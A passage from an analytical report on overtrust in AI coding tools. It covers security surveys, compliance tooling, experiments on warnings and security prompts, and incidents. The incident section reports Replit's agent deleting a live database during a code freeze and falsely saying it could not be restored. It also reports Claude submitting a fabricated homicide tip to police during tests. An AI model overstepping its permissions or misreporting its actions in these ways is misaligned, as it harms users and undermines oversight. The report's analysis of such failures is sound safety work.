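Drawing largely on earlier research, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues attribute unapproved AI use to pressure to be productive, a lack of suitable approved tools and unclear guidance. An employee who pastes a report into a chatbot under such pressure may not have considered whether it is safe. The study can't show how often this happens, because the researchers interviewed leaders rather than employees.

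### Checks before and after deployment

According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, the share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 survey to 64% in the 2026 survey. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them only once, and whose assessments go out of date as the tools change.

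The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 executives, security leaders, academics and others in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026). The Forum asked whether the organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools". A "yes" could mean that experts spend a week attacking each tool to test it, or that someone fills in a form. It could also refer to a customer chatbot rather than a tool that writes code.

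In the same survey, 87% of respondents said AI-related vulnerabilities were the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, so the increase doesn't suggest that organisations are relaxing because they think AI is safe.

#### Missing controls

IBM's annual study of data breaches, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), covers 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. About one in five reported an attack on their AI models or applications, up from 13% in IBM (2025). Of the organisations that reported one, 92% lacked proper *access controls*, the rules that determine which people and programs may use a model and its data. Across all 602 organisations, 40% used access controls on AI.

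There was no comparison group without breaches, so the 92% alone doesn't show that missing controls lead to attacks. But the figures allow a rough comparison between AI-related and other breaches. If 20% of organisations had an AI-related breach and 8% of those had controls, that group accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the 40% of all organisations that had controls. The other 38.4 points must come from the remaining 80% of organisations, so 48% of those had controls, compared with 8% of organisations with AI-related breaches.

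The gap between 8% and 48% is large, but the comparison is valid only if IBM defined controls the same way for both figures. Hindsight could also explain some of the gap, because an organisation that has just suffered an attack on its AI system is likely to say that its controls were not "proper". The figures also cover attacks on AI systems, so they don't show whether AI-written code is vulnerable.

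IBM doesn't report why the controls were missing. A company might have thought its model was safe, had no specialist to set up the controls, or postponed the work to meet a launch date. IBM also sells security products, including tools for securing AI, so it has an interest in presenting missing controls as urgent.

The two surveys' trends seem to conflict. In IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), 63% of breached organisations had no policy for governing AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control* (2026) reports that this share rose to 68% a year later and that five of six governance measures became less common. But IBM studies only organisations that have suffered a breach, and a different set each year. An organisation can also assess a tool before deployment and have no policy on how staff should use it afterwards. Assessment may therefore have become more common even though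 other controls did not keep pace.

#### Useful tools left unused

Some organisations may be neglecting the use of AI with the best record of reducing risk, which is finding and managing vulnerabilities. Half of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 study had AI agents that looked for attackers or responded to attacks, but only 18% used them to find and manage vulnerabilities.

A lack of skills or staff, as well as distrust, could explain why a team doesn't use AI for security. In the Forum's survey, 54% named a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle to doing so, while 39% named uncertainty about risk. A team that already has more known flaws than it can repair may also see little point in finding others. As with careless use, a manager who blamed attitude might miss the staff shortage behind the problem.

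### AI use and unstable releases

DORA has linked AI adoption with less stable releases two years in a row. It measures instability by how often a release needs immediate repair (the change failure rate) and how many releases are unplanned responses to a problem in live software. For example, if three of a team's 20 releases in a month need immediate repair, its change failure rate is 15%.

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% lower *throughput*, the speed and volume of releases. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. DORA's interpretation is that teams have learned to work faster with AI, but their systems for testing and releasing software haven't caught up. *DOP 365* (2026), an episode of the DevOps Paradox podcast, summarises a later DORA report as finding that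 organisations without strong reviews and clear workflows make their existing problems worse when they adopt AI.

Instability is only indirect evidence about security, since a stable release can contain a vulnerability for years. A team that rushes out a fix after a break-in will look less stable by DORA's measure than a team that fails to notice one.

These results also can't show whether trust in AI is to blame, because DORA's adoption score combines trust with use and reliance. A developer who uses AI all day and checks everything could get the same score as one who uses it occasionally and believes whatever it produces, although only the second is overtrusting. If their teams' releases became less stable, the first team might be shipping more changes than it can test, while the second might be shipping changes that nobody has read.

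The cause could run the other way, since a team that spends its days on urgent repairs may turn to AI for help. DORA's statistical model makes this less likely by comparing similar people in similar conditions, but DORA surveyed people at one point in time, so the data can't show whether the repairs or the AI use came first.

### One answer and ten compliance claims

Managers often rely on compliance documents to judge whether their software is secure, and AI now helps fill these in. Several EU laws require companies to assess their own security and keep evidence of it. Software for these assessments often links similar questions from different laws and standards so that a company has to answer them only once.

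Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Amplifier Effect* how two EU-funded platforms they help to develop can multiply a mistake. Suppose a company using one of them answers "yes" when asked whether its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a scan report. The platform copies the answer and the report to three linked questions, including whether the company's products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the scan covered only one of a product's three components, the company now has four unsupported claims, only one of which a person made.

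The researchers estimate the number of claims per answer as:

**claims = 1 + linked questions per additional framework × (frameworks − 1)**

If an answer for one framework (a law or standard) is linked to an average of three questions in each of three other frameworks, it supports an average of 1 + 3 × 3, or 10, claims. AI can increase this number by suggesting new links between questions. On one of the platforms, it can also draft answers to several similar questions, which the user can accept all at once.

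Copying claims can leave their average accuracy unchanged, but it makes the mistakes occur together. If one answer in ten is wrong, ten separate answers contain one mistake on average, and so does one answer copied ten times. But the copied answers are all wrong one time in ten and all right the rest of the time. An auditor might notice a problem if separate answers contradict each other, but copied answers always agree. A manager who sees ten matching claims may take them for ten pieces of evidence that the company is safe.

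Kekatos and colleagues analysed the platforms' design, not their users' behaviour, so nobody knows how often this happens. They propose measuring, among other things, how long people spend on each answer, though a quick "yes" might come from knowing the answer rather than from careless approval.

This problem can also be explained without belief in AI. The platforms copy answers to save work for the small and medium-sized companies they serve. The researchers recommend that users confirm copied answers in some cases, such as when the copy would replace an earlier answer. Confirming them would bring back some of the work that copying was meant to save.

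### Separating belief from pressure

To find out whether belief causes weak oversight, a researcher would have to measure belief, pressure and conduct in the same people. Most of the studies measured only some of these, or measured them together:

| Study | Belief about AI | Pressure or workload | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Practitioners' accounts | Practitioners' accounts | GitHub records, analysed separately |
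| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Raised in interviews | Raised in interviews | Described by developers |
| Wu, Wermke and colleagues | Concern and knowledge of problems | Effort of supervision and pressure to keep up | Reported by developers |
| Snyk, 2024 | Perceived risk | Urgency of adoption | Preparation, reported only by job |
| DORA | Trust, combined with use | Not separated from other conditions | Instability of releases |
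| IBM | Not reported | Not reported | Presence of controls |

The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues comes closest, and it gives more support to pressure than to belief as an explanation. Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. They could have done this without thinking highly of the code. One respondent complained that AI added more work than it saved and that "we are very pressured to use it".

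Respondents who felt more pressure to keep up with others were also more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand, but the correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The survey can't show which came first, and it didn't ask respondents directly whether they thought agents made their software safer.

Pressure for results isn't a complete explanation either. The students in Skitka's flight experiment had no employer pressing them, yet they relied too much on an aid they underestimated. People may check less carefully when a machine is also checking.

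An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers could give professional reviewers the same AI-written code with planted vulnerabilities, vary at random how much time they have, and tell half of them how often the agent's code has failed security tests. With invented results, the share of vulnerabilities found might be:

| | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the agent | 30% | 60% |
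| Information about its failure rate | 35% | 75% |

In this example, correcting people's beliefs raises the share found by 5 percentage points when they are rushed and by 15 when they aren't. Extra time raises it by 30 points without the correction and by 40 with it. A company with these results should spend money on more reviewers before a course on the dangers of AI, because a warning helps less when people don't have time to read the code.

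Interviews could help explain such results. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals, and may ask them what they do when careful checking conflicts with demands for productivity. They intend to keep asking "why" until they reach the values behind each habit. However, people don't always know why they skipped a check, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that they had no time than that they assumed the code was fine.

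## Incidents and what organisations changed after them

In the best-documented incidents involving AI agents and AI-built software, someone had relied on a safeguard that was missing or didn't work. The companies involved announced changes within weeks, but outsiders can rarely tell whether those changes lasted. There is little sign that news of the incidents made developers elsewhere more careful.

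### Replit's deleted database

Replit is a platform whose AI agent builds and runs programs from instructions in plain language. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of a web app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. The database held executives' contact details. Lemkin had been working on the app for nine days, according to a press report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. SFist (2025) reported that he had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes first.

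Lemkin had assumed that the agent would follow his instructions to freeze changes. But a freeze that exists only in chat instructions depends on the model following them every time. If the platform had blocked changes to the live database, the agent's command would have failed however the agent interpreted its instructions.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, began his public reply with "We saw Jason's post," which suggests that the company learned of the deletion from Lemkin rather than from its own monitoring. On 18 July Lemkin had posted screenshots in which the agent called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". The agent's account is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with the real cause.

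The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. The restoration worked when he tried it, as his posts in LatestLY show. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

Replit accepted that its agent had deleted the data, and Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", but The Stack presented it as Lemkin's doing. Each view is partly right, since Lemkin chose to let an agent work on an app with live data, and Replit gave that agent the power to delete the data.

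Masad said that Replit had started automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent could experiment without touching real data. Fortune (2025) reported that he also announced better restoration and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without risking their code. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Separating the databases addresses the cause most directly, because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

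### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to several of the company's outages. The first affected Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing division, in December 2025, and the others affected its shopping website in early March 2026. According to Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, the *Financial Times* broke both stories, and Amazon published rebuttals around 20 February and on 11 March.

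| Point in dispute | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December outage | Engineers let an AI agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment | A person had set up access permissions incorrectly |
| AI's part in the retail outages | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a trend lasting months | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
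| New approval rule | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | Amazon introduced no such rule |

#### The December outage

GeekWire summarised the *Financial Times* story, in which four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption and said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make the changes. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Amazon replied that the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

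The two explanations are compatible. An agent can make a destructive change only if someone has given it enough access, so both the agent's choice and the access contributed. Amazon argued, correctly, that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change, but that doesn't show how likely it is in each case. An engineer with the same permissions might delete a working environment much less often than an agent, or more often, and neither side published a comparison.

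Both sides also had reasons to favour their own version. Amazon sells AI agents to its cloud customers, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous employees, so readers can't assess their motives.

After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to its production systems. This is the best-supported of the changes reported at Amazon because the company announced it itself. The requirement isn't specific to AI, but it would have meant that a second person had to review the agent's access.

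#### The retail outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's website had four high-severity incidents in a single week. In the worst, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Amazon then examined the failures at a regular weekly meeting on 10 March.

Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for that meeting listed new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards among the contributing factors. If the note was accurate, engineers were using AI on important systems before Amazon had worked out how to do so safely. According to Roytburg, the *Financial Times*, which had seen both versions of the document, reported that someone had removed a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

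Amazon said that in the one incident involving an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It called the cause "unrelated to AI", which goes too far. Although the wiki was outdated regardless of AI, an engineer who opened the page might have noticed its age, while one who read only the tool's answer may have had no such clue. The engineer apparently assumed the advice was current.

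Amazon's statement that only one incident involved AI referred to outages from a single week. According to Roytburg, the briefing note traced the trend back to the third quarter of the previous year, so Amazon's statement doesn't contradict it.

Accounts of the approval rule conflict. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the email. Until someone publishes the email or the rule, the requirement is only a reported plan.

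The evidence for a temporary measure is stronger. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites internal documents, reported by several outlets, that describe extra checks on about 335 systems for ordering, payments and other critical functions. Amazon confirmed only that it had updated its internal guidance.

None of these outages involved an attacker, so they are evidence about AI and reliability, not about vulnerabilities. They still count towards an organisation's total risk.

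### Applications that anyone could read

The Swedish company Lovable offers an AI tool that builds web applications for people who may not know how to program. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for its competitor Replit, found that an application built with Lovable let strangers read its users' data. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), he reported that a scan of 1,645 Lovable projects had found the same kind of weakness in 170.

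In these applications, a visitor's browser requests data straight from the database. This is safe only if the database has rules, called *row-level security*, that limit which records each visitor may see. Without them, the page can show a user only their own account while a stranger who sends a different request gets everybody's. The builders could see that their applications worked, and many probably assumed that the tool had also set up the access rules.

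Palmer told Lovable about the problem in March and published his findings at the end of May. In between, Lovable released a security scan for its users. Palmer objected that the scan checked whether access rules existed but not whether they worked. A user could therefore pass the scan with a rule that gave everyone access, and feel more confident than before.

Lovable said publicly that its tool had become better at building secure applications but that its security was not yet where the company wanted it. It also disputed the CVE record, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting the data in their own application. The contract may give customers that responsibility, but someone who uses Lovable to avoid programming is unlikely to know how to test a database's access rules.

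AI's role is clearer here than in the Amazon case because Lovable's tool had generated the applications. But Palmer didn't compare them with applications written by people, so his result doesn't show that AI leaves out access rules more often than people do. He also stood to gain commercially from a competitor's faults. His scan showed that strangers could have read the data, but it didn't show whether criminals had.

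### Anthropic's tests on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic had reported in July and September.

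In the case that drew most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

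Anthropic had relied on a list of forbidden actions to cover whatever Claude might find on a random page. Such a list protects only against dangers that its author thought of or that the model places in a forbidden category. A false witness statement could waste detectives' time and hurt a victim's family, but a model might not class it as "destructive". A list of *permitted* actions, such as reading and scrolling, would have ruled out submitting the form even if nobody had foreseen it.

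Nobody noticed the tip for more than two months:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests | 12 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its own logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

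Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date of notification. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The harm was small partly through luck, because the notification went to the police department's spam folder and no detective followed it up. The same tip could have reached an investigator, so the small harm is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's safeguards worked.

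In July, Anthropic already had reason to look for such behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's review at the time concerned cybersecurity tests, but the tip came from a task on ordinary web pages. An organisation that searches only for repeats of its last incident can easily miss a related one.

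After the October report, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reported the suspension, but *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026) described a restriction on only some types of access. The suspension protects outside websites from these tests much better than another instruction would. However, it doesn't cover Anthropic's other internal uses of Claude, and it makes the tests less like how customers use the model.

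Responsibility is easier to assign in this case because Anthropic couldn't blame a customer. It built the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test itself. But nearly everything known about Claude's behaviour comes from Anthropic's own report, and the news coverage mostly adds how the police reacted.

### What an incident can and can't reveal

A concrete failure can persuade people when a general warning hasn't. PHP's maintainers, for instance, made a known flaw their top priority only after researchers showed that an attacker could exploit it. A single incident can prove that a safeguard fails under certain conditions, but not how often that happens.

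Suppose an agent does serious damage once in 10,000 tasks, and each of 1,000 teams gives it 2,400 tasks a year. About 790 teams will have no incident that year. The others will have about 240 incidents among them, and if one in twenty becomes public, the press will report 12. Most teams will conclude from experience that the agent is safe, while people who follow the news will read about a serious incident about once a month. Neither group can work out the true rate, because they don't know how many tasks went well.

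Whether an incident becomes public also depends on who is involved. Lemkin had a large audience and posted about his loss as it happened. Amazon's December outage might have stayed unknown if employees hadn't talked to a newspaper, since no customer had complained. The false tip became public because Anthropic searched its logs and published what it found. A company that never searches its logs can look safer than Anthropic because it has nothing to report.

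#### When the record is wrong

Mistakes about an incident can persist after they are corrected. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the deletion led to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite the Replit case as an example of an irreversible error.

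The disputed Amazon rule also appears in the research literature. Jost and colleagues write in the introduction to their experiment with Gemini that an outage prompted Amazon to involve senior engineers in problems arising from AI-assisted changes, but they don't mention Amazon's denial. Their experiment doesn't depend on the example, but a reader who sees the claim in several papers may think it has been independently confirmed.

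People can also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* pointed out that the AWS outage of October 2025, which took down Fortnite and Reddit, came from an error in the system that translates website names into network addresses. A manager who banned coding agents because of that outage would lose the agents' benefits without fixing the weakness that caused it.

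#### The reply that a person was at fault

People can blame almost any incident on misuse of the tool, because someone must have given the AI its access or accepted its advice. Amazon blamed permissions, Lovable pointed to its customers' responsibilities, and some coverage of the Replit incident blamed Lemkin.

This reply can be correct about responsibility and still mislead people about risk. If a tool makes a dangerous mistake easy and many customers make it, they will suffer losses whoever is to blame. Palmer's scan is useful because it shows how common the mistake is. A single exposed project may have had a careless builder, but when one in ten projects exposes its data, a company that wants fewer leaks has to change the tool, because it can't choose more careful customers.

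Assigning blame is often less important for preventing a repeat than it seems. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data from a rogue agent, a careless employee or an agent that had misread a careless employee's request. Blame matters more for trust, because a manager who accepts that the December outage was purely "user error" has no reason to reconsider what an agent can safely do alone.

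### Whether anything changed afterwards

An announcement is good evidence that a company wanted to respond, but not that the response worked or that the company kept it up. The changes differ in how much they rely on people's continued attention, and each would need a different check:

| Organisation | Announced or reported change | What could undo it | Evidence that it had lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
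| Replit | Separate development and live databases | Users connecting an agent to live data anyway | Agents in development failing to reach live data in repeated tests |
| Amazon, after December | Peer review for production access | Colleagues approving without reading | Records of changes that reviewers rejected |
| Amazon, after March | Extra checks on about 335 systems | The 90-day limit | Permanent safeguards after the limit passed |
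| Lovable | Security scan | Builders trusting a scan that misses faulty rules | A lower share of exposed applications in a new scan |
| Anthropic | No live internet access in evaluations | Restoring access before the monitoring works | Monitoring that catches planted misbehaviour |

Replit's change is the most likely to last when people are busy, because the platform can enforce it automatically. Amazon's peer review depends on colleagues having time to read what they approve. Roytburg reported that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The first round mostly affected middle managers, so the cuts don't prove that Amazon was short of reviewers. But a rule that adds work for senior engineers is harder to sustain when there are fewer of them.

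A 90-day measure can still be substantive. Amazon reportedly meant the extra checks to protect its critical systems while it built longer-term safeguards. If the period began in March, it ended in June, and the useful evidence would be what replaced the checks. Anthropic's suspension has no fixed end date and lasts until the company is satisfied with its own monitoring, so its value depends on how demanding that standard is and whether anyone else can check it.

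#### Trust outside the affected companies

Surveys show no clear drop in trust after these incidents. DORA's 2025 survey closed on 21 July, three days after Lemkin's post, so it could have captured very little of the reaction. In Stack Overflow's surveys, favourability towards AI tools barely changed between 2025 and 2026. The incidents may have lowered opinion while better tools raised it, and a yearly average can't separate the two effects.

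Knowing about incidents doesn't seem to make people check agents' actions more. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to approve some actions without close review, though some of these developers may have kept agents away from live data instead.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant who publicised the Amazon story, told Rogelberg that everyone would deploy AI and that he objected to speed for its own sake, not to using AI. If other practitioners reacted as he did, incidents may have changed how fast companies hand work to agents without changing the general trust in AI that surveys measure.

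Records from a single platform, such as Replit, could provide a better test. The company could compare how often customers used the planning mode, restored an earlier version or gave the agent access to live data in the months before and after July 2025. It would have to separate the effect of the news from the effect of its own new features, perhaps by looking first at the days before those features arrived. If customers became more cautious but less so again by September, that would suggest the story had frightened them without changing their habits.

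#### Government policy

The clearest change outside the companies was in government policy. Prokerala reported that Anthropic's disclosures had prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, and Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) described a White House mandate to report security incidents. Anthropic had briefed the White House on its cases, so a connection is plausible. But OpenAI had also disclosed incidents that year, so the false tip alone probably didn't cause the directive.

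Mandatory reporting could make public disclosure somewhat less uneven, because companies would no longer be free to choose whether to disclose. It can't reveal incidents that nobody has detected, such as the false tip, which went undetected for its first 72 days. As with CVE records, a rising count wouldn't show that AI was becoming more dangerous unless the government also knew how many tasks agents had performed.

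## Warnings, instructions and checks that try to correct overtrust

Some developers use an AI suggestion even after a warning that it is insecure. Asking the AI for secure code has worked better in some tests, although it can add new risks. Automatic checks can stop flawed code even if its author thinks it is secure, but they catch only the kinds of flaw they are set up to find.

Even a breach doesn't reliably make developers more careful. *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL* (2025), a survey of 863 people who write code, found that in almost half of cases a breach led to no improvement in code security or only a brief one. The survey covered secure coding in general, not just AI-written code.

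A company that wants a lasting improvement can try to change what its developers believe, what they ask for, or what it allows to ship. Take the page that shows customers other people's invoices:

| What the remedy changes | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person's belief | A warning that AI often leaves out permission checks | The developer decides that this code is an exception |
| The request | An instruction that customers may see only their own invoices | The AI follows it incompletely |
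| What may ship | A test that blocks the release if one customer can open another's invoice | Nobody writes the test |

### Warnings about insecure suggestions

A website should store a *hash* of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, instead of the password itself. Otherwise, a thief who copied the database could log in as anyone. MD5, an old hashing method, is a poor choice because it is so fast that attackers can test billions of guesses per second. Safer methods, such as bcrypt, are deliberately slow.

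Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, tested what would stop developers from accepting MD5. They gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task under four conditions. In three, developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5.

The researchers studied security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and password-storage guidelines from OWASP and NIST. These measures made developers more aware of security. Still, 32% of those warned that the AI's recommendation was insecure accepted a weak suggestion. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

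The 32% doesn't show how well the notice worked, because that depends on how many developers would have accepted the suggestion without it. The notice changed the decisions of 48% of developers if 80% would otherwise have accepted, but only 8% if 40% would have. Bappy and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. The sample was also small. Four equal groups would have had 19 people each, so one person would count for about five percentage points.

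Warnings in everyday use may work less well than this notice did, because in this case the assistant's suggestion really was insecure. If a tool attached the same warning to every suggestion, most of the warnings would be about sound code, and developers would have good reason to ignore them.

### Thinking before accepting

Some remedies make people think about a problem before they accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such remedies with 199 people, using pictures of meals instead of code. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI advised them, but it picked the wrong ingredient to replace on a quarter of the questions.

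Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs *cognitive forcing*. When the AI was wrong, participants chose which ingredient to replace as follows:

| Group | Followed the wrong advice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Saw advice immediately | 64% | 8% |
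| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | | 49% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than a short wait.

Cognitive forcing also seems to have made people reject some good advice. Across all questions, participants chose the right ingredient about equally often with it (57%) and without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. A company might still accept that tradeoff for code if following bad advice could expose customers' data and rejecting good advice only wastes time.

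Average trust in the AI was 3.7 out of 5 with cognitive forcing and 3.9 without it, so people can rely on a machine less without trusting it much less. However, they tended to do better on the misleading questions with designs they liked less, so developers might switch such a feature off. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from cognitive forcing.

Before reading the agent's code, a reviewer could apply the idea by writing down who should be able to open the invoice page. The benefit might be smaller than it was with meals, because the right ingredient was visible in the picture, but nothing in the code shows that a permission check is missing.

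#### Showing more than one answer

Another way to make people doubt an answer is to show them a second one that disagrees. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) studied this with AI-written passages, some of which contained errors. Readers who saw inconsistent passages thought the AI was less capable but understood the material better, and the benefit was greatest with two passages. Bappy and colleagues cite this as evidence that inconsistent answers reduce overreliance. That is a reasonable inference, but the experiment tested reading comprehension, not whether people accept or reject code.

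For code, the method works best on mistakes the AI makes only some of the time. Suppose a model leaves out a permission check in half its attempts. If the first program lacks the check, a second attempt has a 50% chance of including it, which would reveal the difference. If the model leaves it out 95% of the time, that chance is only 5%, and a developer who sees two matching programs may become more confident in the flawed code.

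### Asking developers for secure code

A manager can also ask for security without mentioning the risks of AI. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, tested this with 80 freelance developers, who had to write code to register new users. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 20 and scored each program from 0 to 7 on how well it protected passwords.

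| Instruction | Initially left passwords unprotected | Average initial score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 |

One sentence about security made a large and statistically significant difference, whether or not the researchers also told people to use AI. Telling them to use AI had no significant effect. The result concerns one well-known flaw, which the sentence named, so a vaguer request to "make it secure" might have less effect.

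Developers underestimated how much they needed the reminder. Of the 40 who received it, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely anyway, but only six of the 40 who didn't receive it hashed the passwords in their first submission. If a manager asked developers whether they needed such instructions, they would probably say no even when they did.

Among people told to use AI and pay attention to security, none of the 13 who used AI left passwords unprotected, but six of the seven who didn't use it did. AI may not explain the difference, because the seven had ignored the instruction to use it and may also have paid less attention to the one about security. Jost and colleagues, who told all their participants to pay attention to security and assigned the tools at random, found no significant benefit from AI.

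### Asking the AI for secure code

Developers rarely mention security in their requests to AI, so a company could add a standard security paragraph to every request. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, measured how such a paragraph affects whole web applications. He wrote 100 specifications, ranging from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several kinds of user, and finalized them before the experiment began.

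Two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, built each application twice, for a total of 400. One request contained only the specification and a note about making the program run. The other was the same but added a paragraph of security requirements. These included hashing passwords with a strong method, keeping database commands separate from users' input and letting users act only on their own data.

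Andročec then ran the same set of scanners on every application. Some inspected the code, and others probed the running program.

| Agent | Findings per application without the paragraph | Findings per application with it | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20.15 | 13.18 | 0.65 |
| Codex | 20.04 | 13.84 | 0.69 |

The *rate ratio* here is the number of findings per application with the paragraph divided by the number without it, so 0.65 means 35% fewer findings. Andročec gives 0.65 as the main result, but it is the ratio for Claude Code. Its confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.71, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Across all 400 applications, there were 4,019 findings without the paragraph and 2,702 with it, a ratio of 0.67.

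A third fewer findings doesn't mean a third less risk. Andročec didn't confirm that anyone could exploit the findings, and most of the reduction was in simple problems such as missing security headers, which are instructions to a visitor's browser about what a page may do. A scanner counts a missing header and an SQL injection flaw as one finding each. The fall in high-severity findings in the applications' own code, from 103 to 54, is better evidence of a real improvement.

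The paragraph also seemed to help less with complex applications. It reduced findings by about 40% in the two simpler groups of specifications and by 26% to 30% in the two more complex ones, although the evidence for this difference is weak.

#### The cost in extra packages

A *dependency* is a ready-made package that a program relies on. If someone finds a vulnerability in the package, every application that uses it may be exposed. The security paragraph roughly doubled the number of dependencies that the applications declared, from about three to just over six on average. The number of high-severity findings therefore rose overall:

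| High-severity findings | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| In the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| In dependencies | 198 | 344 |
| Total | 301 | 398 |

The agents often treated a security requirement as a feature to build. Andročec compared 38 pairs of JavaScript applications whose specifications didn't mention users or accounts. When the request included a paragraph of security requirements, 36 of the 38 applications declared a package for logins or user sessions, compared with 17 without the paragraph. For example, the request for a page that greets visitors by name included a requirement to hash passwords, which such a page doesn't need.

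Individual dependencies weren't more dangerous on average. In 86 comparable pairs of JavaScript applications, the number of dependencies rose by a factor of 2.20 and the number of high-severity warnings about them rose by a factor of 1.79. This suggests that the paragraph didn't make the agents choose worse packages, but the company still has more packages to update. Some of the warnings may concern parts of a package that the application never uses.

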